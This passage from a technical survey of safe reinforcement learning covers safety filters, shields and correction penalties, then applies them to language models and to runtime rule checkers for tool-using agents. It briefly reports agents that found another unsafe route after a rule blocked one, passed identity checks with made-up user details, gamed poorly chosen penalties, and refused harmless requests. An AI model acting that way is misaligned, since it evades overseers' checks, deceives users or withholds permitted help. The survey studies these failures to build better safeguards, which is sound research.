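Hamilton and colleagues ranked the configurations by how well the agents performed without the corrector. Ordinary training with a penalty for violations was the most consistent, but it allows violations while the agent learns. When training must also be safe, they recommend a corrector with a penalty for corrections. With PPO, this combination often performed best.

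The switching filter with an explicit safe set was the best corrector to train with. The study attributes this to the filter's late interventions, which let the agent gather more varied experience. PPO benefited more than SAC, but this comparison is weak for docking because SAC agents almost never docked in any configuration and the task's designers had chosen its rewards with PPO in mind.

### A benchmark of provably safe methods

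The correctors in the 880-agent study also differed in how they assessed safety. Krasowski and colleagues gave every method the same safe set and varied only how it corrected actions. Replacement substituted a random safe action, projection chose the safe action closest to the one the agent proposed, and masking restricted the agent to safe actions from the start, as a pre-shield does. They tested these methods with five learning algorithms and ten seeds each, on a pendulum and on a simulated drone moving in a vertical plane.

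No protected agent broke the safety rules during training, while unprotected agents kept breaking them even after their learning had levelled off. On the drone task, replacement earned more reward on average and needed fewer corrections than projection or masking. The protected agents learned about as quickly as the unprotected ones, or faster.

Krasowski and colleagues suggest that projection did worse because it moves an unsafe proposal only to the edge of what is permitted, which often leaves the drone with few safe actions at the next step. After several unsafe proposals in a row, the drone has almost no room to manoeuvre. Small numerical errors near the edge can also leave the optimisation without a solution. A random safe action tends to move the system away from the edge and gives the learner more varied experience. Hamilton and colleagues' preference for switching over barrier filters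 is consistent with this.

Penalising agents for corrections gave the highest reward and the fewest corrections, with both replacement and projection. Penalised agents outperformed the average unprotected agent. Storing the executed action helped with projection, where it is usually close to the action the agent proposed, but hurt with replacement, where it may be one the policy would rarely choose. The harm was greatest with PPO, which is consistent with the docking task, where PPO agents that stored executed actions failed.

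The tests covered two small stabilisation tasks, and Krasowski and colleagues do not claim that their ranking applies to harder ones. They also warn that an agent might exploit a badly chosen penalty, for example by avoiding corrections even when this makes it worse at the task.

### Why a perfect filter need not lower the return

Oh and colleagues proved that an agent trained and deployed behind the same perfect filter loses no performance in the long run compared with the best policy that avoids failure with certainty. For the delivery robot, that policy earns 9.6 per trip. The comparison excludes the unsafe policy, which earns 9.7.

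Let φ(s, a) be the action that the perfect filter carries out when the agent proposes a. The best achievable return behind the filter satisfies

V(s) = max over all a of ( r(s, φ(s, a)) + γE[V(s′)] )

where s′ is the state that follows φ(s, a). The best return for an agent that may choose only safe actions satisfies

V(s) = max over safe a of ( r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] )

An agent behind the filter can execute any safe action by proposing it, and no proposal can lead to an unsafe one, so both maxima range over the same set of executed actions. This makes the equations equivalent, and they have only one solution because γ is below 1. If a policy's return is within ε of the best possible behind the filter, the policy and filter together are also within ε of the best safe policy's return.

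This result does not depend on which action the filter substitutes. Even if the filter replaces a forbidden move from position 0 to −1 with staying at 0, an agent trained with the filter learns that moving to 1 earns a reward and proposes that move instead.

The theorem makes several assumptions:

- A perfect filter exists, and every training episode starts in its safe set.
- The transitions and rewards do not change over time, and the rewards are bounded.
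- The learning algorithm converges on ordinary MDPs of this kind, and still explores enough behind the filter.
- The same filter stays on at deployment.

The last assumption rules out correcting actions only during training or only at deployment. The result also covers only the performance the agent eventually reaches, so training may take longer. An overcautious filter lowers the best performance the agent can reach. For example, if a shield blocks the ledge on 30% of trips, the best the delivery robot can do is 8.8.

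Oh and colleagues tested the idea on Safety Gymnasium's simulated car, with five runs per method. In one task, the car drove to a goal among pillars, and in the other it circled quickly inside a square wall. They combined the filter with SAC and compared it with Constrained Policy Optimization and with unfiltered SAC, whose episodes ended at the first violation.

One version of the filter simulated a fallback policy for up to 100 steps and allowed an action only if the car could then come to a stop. With this filter, SAC had no violations in either task. Another version used a neural network to estimate safety and had some violations, but fewer than either competitor. Both filtered learners at least matched the final return of unfiltered SAC, and the simulating filter gave a significantly higher return on the circling task. Constrained Policy Optimization took far longer to learn, eventually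 matching the others on the goal task but staying below the best filtered learner on the circling task.

The figure of zero violations covers only task training. It excludes any failures from the earlier stage, in which Oh and colleagues trained the fallback policy and the safety network for 2 million simulator steps, at least 13 times as many as the filtered learner needed for either task. The same filter could serve many tasks with the same car and obstacles, so this earlier training would not have to be repeated for each one.

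The comparison with Constrained Policy Optimization also has the kind of weakness that Hamilton and colleagues criticise. Oh and colleagues tuned the threshold of the network-based filter for each task, but ran Constrained Policy Optimization using its released settings and a network with a quarter as many units per layer.

### When the best policy behind a filter is unsafe without it

The theorem applies to the policy and the filter together, so it is compatible with the findings on dependence. When a shield corrects a robot without a penalty, proposing the ledge on every trip is an optimal policy. This policy earns 9.6 with no falls when shielded, but falls 30 times per 1,000 trips on its own. Likewise, the drone policy earned 214.1 with its filter and 31.2 without it.

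If the filter is perfect, a correction penalty can separate such policies without lowering the best achievable return, because the best safe policy can propose safe actions directly and avoid the penalty. In practice, a learner may not find that policy. The drone's return fell to 202.4 when α was 100.

The proof also shows why adding a filter only at deployment can hurt performance, since the policy has then learned to solve a different problem. In experiments with *FAITH*, the learned filter for robots, return dropped when the task policy was not trained through the filter, because the policy had not adapted to the corrections. Safety also got slightly worse, perhaps because the policy proposed more unsafe actions and so gave the filter poorer data to learn from.

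### Filtered training against an opponent

In a competitive game, an opponent can look for weaknesses in a cautious policy. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) extends the theorem to two players. It proves that when both players act through perfect filters, any equilibrium, where neither player can gain by switching policies, is also an equilibrium among safe policies in the original game. If a player could gain by switching to another safe policy in the original game, it could make the same gain in the filtered game by proposing the same actions, which its filter would leave unchanged. The result assumes that both players stick to safe policies.

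The experiments simulated two four-legged robots, each trying to reach the other's end of a 5.2 m by 3 m field. A robot lost at once if it fell, left the field or caused a collision. The new method trained a filter against a simulated adversary, then trained the task policy with the filter on and kept it on at deployment. The four baselines used early termination, a fixed penalty for violations, Constrained Policy Optimization or a Lagrange multiplier. The experimenters also tested each baseline with the same filter added at deployment.

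| Method | Games won | Games without own violation | Games won, filter added afterwards | Games without own violation, filter added afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter in training and deployment | 76.5% | 90.0% | – | – |
| Early termination | 56.0% | 84.2% | 51.3% | 87.6% |
| Fixed penalty | 52.8% | 75.9% | 53.5% | 89.2% |
| Constrained Policy Optimization | 37.6% | 65.3% | 40.5% | 84.3% |
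| Lagrange multiplier | 37.2% | 69.1% | 44.6% | 91.5% |

Adding the filter after training made every competing method safer, and one became slightly safer than the new method, but none won nearly as often as the new method. In a second game, where one robot attacked and the other defended, adding the filter after training reduced the early-termination policy's win rate from 68.1% to 46.0%. Policies trained without the filter repeatedly proposed unsafe actions, so its corrections kept interrupting their play.

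This is the clearest evidence that a filter added after training can make an agent safe without making it skilled. It also shows a gap between the theorem and practice, since the robots trained with a learned filter still broke a rule in one game out of ten. The paper does not establish how much an imperfect filter weakens the equilibrium result.

The researchers also played a real robot against a person, with ten trials in each role. The robot with the filter reached the line in 7 trials as attacker and defended it successfully in 7 as defender, compared with 5 and 6 for early termination. These differences are too small to show which method is better. The human reached higher speeds against the filtered robot, so the trials were not identical.

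### Training behind a filter that will come off

Sometimes a filter is too slow or needs too much information to run at deployment. A filter for a team of robots has to compare every pair of robots and needs each robot's position and proposed action. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) measured 16.9 ms per correction for 20 robots, a third of the time available for each decision. They therefore wanted to train with the filter and deploy without it.

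A policy trained with SAC behind a safety filter collided in 98% of episodes once the filter was removed. The paper gives two causes. The critic had overvalued unsafe proposed actions because the filter had replaced them with harmless ones. The filter had also kept the robots out of near-collisions, so the policy had no experience of escaping from them.

Their method deals with each cause separately. The learner stores executed actions and uses an off-policy algorithm that never estimates the value of an action missing from its data. The training program also generates thousands of artificial near-collisions, so no robot has to enter these situations. It uses the filter to find the right action in each one and trains the policy to imitate those actions.

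Gadipudi and colleagues also proved a limit on the damage that copying errors can do. If the unfiltered policy breaks the barrier condition dh/dt ≥ −κh by at most ν, then a robot that starts in the safe set always satisfies

h ≥ −ν/κ

With a safety margin of 0.1 m and κ = 1 per second, the robots cannot collide as long as ν stays below 0.1 m/s. Errors do not build up over time. The bound applies to robots that control their velocity directly, and ν has to stay small in every state the robots reach. Copying the filter accurately in made-up states ensures that ν stays small only if those states resemble the ones the robots reach.

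In 1,800 simulated episodes with one to three robots, policies that sensed only nearby objects had no collisions, which is consistent with a true collision rate of up to about 0.17%. Policies that observed the whole scene collided in 7% to 8% of episodes in the most crowded version of the scene. An earlier method, which trains the policy with a filter that corrects its actions and adds a barrier term to the reward, had collisions in up to 44% of episodes with local sensing and 67% with the whole scene.

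A policy trained with three robots also worked in teams of 20 without retraining, though it stayed free of collisions only in teams of up to eight. Each decision took 0.6 ms per robot. The policy still needs the information in the filter, but it learns this during training, and no separate program checks the robots' actions afterward.

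## The same choice for language models

A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In MDP terms, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and each action adds a token. The transitions are known exactly, because adding a given token to a given text always produces the same longer text. This lets a program look ahead in text as reliably as Giacobbe and Kroening's shield could in the Atari emulator.

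Designers of language models lack an agreed set of failure states. No sensor can detect whether a text is harmful, and people often disagree about it. Researchers therefore use a learned judge, a network trained on people's labels to give each text a harm score. Methods that retrain the model and methods that correct its output both depend on these scores, so their guarantees apply to the score and not to the harm itself.

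Agents that use tools, for example to run programs or transfer money, also have unknown transitions, because the results depend on the outside world. Designers usually protect these agents with written rules.

### Safe RLHF

The standard way to train a language model on people's preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which response people will prefer, and the language model learns to produce responses with higher predicted rewards. A single preference can combine conflicting judgements about helpfulness and harm. For example, a detailed answer to a request for help with a crime is more helpful than a refusal but also more harmful.

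Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, separated the two judgements and treated harm as the cost in a constrained MDP:

1. Annotators label a response safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence or privacy violation. They then rank pairs of responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness.
2. A reward model R learns the helpfulness rankings, and a cost model C learns the harmfulness rankings. Training also pushes C above zero for responses labelled harmful and below zero for the rest.
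3. Reinforcement learning raises the average reward while a Lagrange multiplier λ penalises cost.

Ideally, C would be at most zero for every response to every prompt. Dai and colleagues considered this too difficult to guarantee with reinforcement learning and limited the average instead:

maximise E[R] subject to J_C = E[C] + d ≤ 0

The constant d sets how strict the limit is. With d = 3, the average cost must be −3 or lower. After each round, the multiplier changes according to

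ln λ ← ln λ + α λ J_C

where α is a step size. Working with the logarithm keeps λ positive and makes it change faster when it is already large.

This average can mask more harm than the delivery robot's could, because a harmless response has a negative cost, whereas a safe trip has a cost of zero. With a limit of zero, nine responses that score −1 can offset one that scores +9.

Dai and colleagues applied the procedure three times to Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. Before the second and third rounds, they also looked for prompts that still produced harmful responses and added them to the training set. On a test set they compiled themselves, human annotators judged 53.08% of Alpaca's responses harmful, compared with 2.45% of those from the final model, Beaver-v3.

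Helpfulness improved as well. Human evaluators rated Beaver-v3 364 Elo points above Alpaca, which on the usual Elo scale means they would prefer its response about 89% of the time. Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed penalties between 0.01 and 100. The extreme values sacrificed either helpfulness or harmlessness, and the moderate ones still did worse than the adjustable multiplier.

In the third round, the learned cost model correctly classified 85.88% of test responses as safe or unsafe, and annotators agreed on safety only 66.53% of the time. A policy can therefore meet the limit on J_C and still produce responses that many people would call harmful.

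### What later training methods changed

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) describes two successors to Safe RLHF, which limits only average cost. One, from 2025, replaces the average with a limit that holds with high confidence. The other, from 2026, constrains the whole distribution of costs. A third successor, SafeDPO, keeps Safe RLHF's aim but replaces reinforcement learning with supervised learning on preference data, which is simpler to run.

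*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty instead of an adjustable multiplier. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the original scheme to models that take images as input.

Safe RLHF was supported by experiments but not proofs. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that its algorithms converge to the best policy within the cost limit. The algorithms learn directly from human feedback without a reward model, and they cover continuing conversations, whereas Safe RLHF handled single exchanges.

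Collecting feedback this way involves running slightly altered copies of the policy, some of which may be unsafe. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives an algorithm that, with high probability, keeps every policy it runs, including the altered copies, within the safety constraint. This is the language-model version of safe exploration. It matters most when the feedback comes from real users, since a harmful response does limited damage if only a paid annotator reads it.

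### Tracking a safety budget during generation

Retraining a model is expensive, and designers may have to repeat it when safety requirements change. *Safety Context Injection* (2026) adds that retraining may not keep pace with new ways of getting harmful answers out of a model. Inference-time methods leave the model unchanged and control which text it produces.

Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, adapted the budget tracker that Sootla and colleagues had designed for simulated robots. A number z starts at the budget d and shrinks as the text incurs cost. Their algorithm, InferenceGuard, builds a response in blocks of 32 tokens:

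1. The model generates N possible continuations.
2. The algorithm updates z for each one. If z has fallen to zero or below, the continuation receives a large penalty. Otherwise, its score depends on how helpful it is.
3. If every continuation is over budget, the model tries again, avoiding tokens that it used at the same positions in the failed attempt.
4. The algorithm keeps the best quarter and extends them in the same way until the response is complete.

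Suppose the budget is 10 and an unfinished response has already used 6 of it. A continuation that uses 5 more would exceed the budget, so it receives the penalty, while one that uses 3 more can remain a candidate.

A response with a low cost so far can still end badly. One version of InferenceGuard therefore adds a critic, a network of about 0.7 billion parameters that reads the language model's internal state. The critic predicts whether any budget will remain at the end and how helpful the finished response will be.

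Ji and colleagues prove that the optimal policy stays within budget with probability one, as in Sootla and colleagues' method. The practical algorithm searches a limited number of samples, so it may not find that policy. If the last retry fails, it continues with text that is over budget. The proof assumes that costs are never negative. A cost model like the one in Safe RLHF gives harmless text negative scores, so the tracker has to count these as zero.

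### Training and inference compared on the same models

Ji and colleagues tested InferenceGuard on both Alpaca and Beaver-v3, which allows a direct comparison between training a model to be safe and correcting its output. The prompts came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a publicly available safety dataset. A response counted as safe if its total cost was at most 10.

| System | Safe responses | Average reward | Seconds per response |
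|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 29.47% | 6.15 | 1.1 |
| Alpaca, best of 500 responses with budget tracker | 65.74% | 7.78 | 145 |
| Beaver-v3 | 75.89% | 5.83 | 1.2 |
| Alpaca with InferenceGuard and critic | 91.04% | 6.81 | 71 |
| Beaver-v3 with InferenceGuard and critic | 100% | 10.27 | 39 |

Correction at inference time made Alpaca safer than training did, and combining the two worked best. But InferenceGuard added about 70 seconds to each Alpaca response, or about 19,400 hours of compute per million responses. Training happens only once, and Beaver-v3 was almost as fast as Alpaca.

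The comparison also favours InferenceGuard because the cost model that guided its search was also used to score the results. By that model's scores, 75.89% of Beaver-v3's responses were safe, whereas human annotators in the earlier study had judged 97.55% harmless. The two studies used different prompts, but they also defined "safe" differently.

A response with a low cost score may not even make sense. When Ji and colleagues used the cost model to steer Alpaca token by token with ARGS, an older method, 81.6% of responses counted as safe, but the average reward fell to 0.19. Many were very short, and the printed examples are barely grammatical.

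Chittepu and colleagues made a second comparison, using a simpler form of inference-time correction. The unchanged model generates 20 complete responses, and a program picks the one with the highest value of

r − λc

where r is the reward model's score and c is the cost model's. They calculated λ in advance from 2,000 prompts with 20 responses each. In theory, the best policy for a given λ chooses each response y with a probability proportional to

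π_ref(y) × exp( (r − λc) / β )

where π_ref is the original model and β sets how closely the policy must stay to it. Because this policy changes smoothly, average cost falls steadily as λ rises, and a simple search finds the λ that meets the budget.

The same smoothing would solve the delivery robot's problem with its multiplier. If β = 1 and the original policy takes each route half the time, λ = 5.64 makes the robot cross the wet ledge one time in three.

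Selection can only choose from responses the model already produces. For Llama-3.2-3B, λ = 0.605 met an average cost limit of −4, but a limit of −4.5 required λ = 17.4, and no value of λ met a limit of −5. Training can go further because it changes which responses the model is likely to produce.

On 1,024 test prompts, Safe RLHF gave the Llama model the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness. The strongest inference-time method, picking the best of 20 responses, came close to SafeDPO. This ranking doesn't necessarily contradict the results for InferenceGuard, because Ji and colleagues also found that choosing among complete responses did worse than training, even with 500 candidates. InferenceGuard's advantage came from correcting the response while the model was still writing it.

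The results depended on the judge. According to learned reward and cost models, selecting by reward alone gave highly harmful responses, and the calibrated λ corrected this. When GPT-4o-mini rated the same responses, λ made almost no difference. Chittepu and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini's helpfulness and harmlessness ratings correlated at 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the learned models, and concluded that it does not separate the two qualities well. That is plausible, but the judges could also disagree because selection mainly exploited errors that the learned cost models share.

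Unlike a helicopter, a language model can usually refuse to act, so refusal serves as a backup policy. *Safety Game* (2025) builds on this by choosing among candidate responses under a risk limit for each prompt, with a safe default always available. But refusing makes a model less useful, and *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) describes refusal of harmless requests as a persistent problem even in models trained for safety.

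### Written rules for agents that use tools

A harmful response has to pass through a reader before it does damage, but an agent with tools can delete a file or send money directly. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, introduced a language for rules that a program checks before the agent acts. Each rule has three parts, as in this example for bank transfers:

- **Trigger:** the agent is about to transfer money.
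- **Check:** the recipient is not a verified family member.
- **Enforcement:** ask the user for permission.

Other rules stop the agent, carry out a fixed action or tell the language model to reconsider. Unlike the shield for the hot-water tank, AgentSpec does not calculate which states are still safe, so the person who writes a rule has to work out in advance which actions lead to harm.

In one test, an agent controlling a robot received household tasks from the SafeAgentBench benchmark. Without rules, it completed between 15% and 79% of the dangerous tasks in each of nine hazard categories, and none in the tenth. Adding rules reduced this to zero in every category, but also lowered its success rate on safe tasks from 58.62% to 54.26%. Checking the rules took 1.11 milliseconds on average, while the agent took 9.82 seconds per task.

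Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks in the benchmark, so the result is weak evidence about hazards that nobody anticipated. One rule let the agent pour liquid only onto objects listed as allowed to get wet. It covered 96 of the 250 dangerous scenarios, but its safety depends entirely on which objects are listed.

A second test used RedCode-Exec, a set of 750 risky programming requests. The language model refused 328 of them on its own, including all 30 requests to delete sensitive files. It tried to run programs for the other 422, and the rules flagged 333 of these, or 79%. Excluding two categories in which the programs turned out not to contain the requested flaw, the rules flagged 91%. On inspection, the researchers approved 58 of the flagged programs as harmless. Checks took 2.83 milliseconds, compared with 25.4 seconds for the agent's own work.

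These results reflect both the model's trained caution and the protection the rules add. Wang and colleagues did not compare the rules with extra safety training for the same agent, and no one appears to have made that comparison for tool-using agents.

Language models can also write the rules, but less reliably. After seeing a tenth of the scenarios, OpenAI's o1 model wrote rules that caught 87.26% of the risky programs in the rest. Some of these rules protected only the files named in the examples. Its rules for the household robot caught 70.96% of unsafe cases. One banned pouring altogether, even to water a plant, and another did not cover the danger of heating a kettle full of wine.

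### From policy documents to whole sequences of actions

Many organisations already have written policies, but in ordinary prose that a program cannot check. Chen, Kang and Li (2025), in *ShieldAgent*, used GPT-4o to turn such documents into rules in linear temporal logic, the notation that engineers use for classical shields. For each action the agent proposes, ShieldAgent works as follows:

1. It retrieves the rules that apply to that type of action.
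2. It uses tools and a language model to decide which of the relevant conditions are true, such as whether a message contains private data.
3. It calculates how well the rules fit the situation with the action and without it, giving more weight to more important rules.
4. It allows the action if P(with action) − P(without action) ≥ ε, where the user chooses ε.

Chen and colleagues weight the rules because the automatic translation makes mistakes, and treating every rule as absolute would block too many safe actions. Weighting them reduces false alarms but loses the certainty of a classical shield.

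The ShieldAgent benchmark contains recorded runs by web agents under attack, from six web environments. ShieldAgent identified 90.1% of the rule violations, with a false-positive rate of 4.8%, and reduced inference time by 58.2%. If these rates held in ordinary use and 10 in every 1,000 actions broke a rule, ShieldAgent would catch about nine of the 10 violations and also flag about 48 harmless actions. The benchmark cannot measure how many tasks these interruptions would stop an agent from finishing, because the runs are recorded.

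Checking one action at a time can miss harm that comes from a sequence. An agent may have permission to read a confidential file and to send emails, but not to send an email after reading the file. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) adds rules about the order of tool calls and enforces them as the model generates each call. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes allowing low-risk sequences, blocking unacceptable ones and sending uncertain cases to a person.

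*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, concludes that run-time monitoring best combines practicality and demonstrated safety, but notes that monitoring's guarantees cover only one step or a short horizon. It also reports that agents sometimes found another unsafe route after a rule blocked the first, or passed an identity check by supplying user details they had made up.

*Soteria* (2026) checks the whole sequence of tool calls. It defines a run as conformant if the sequence satisfies every written specification and the inputs to each call meet that tool's stated conditions. If the only condition on a payment is that the account exists, a run that pays the wrong person can still be conformant.
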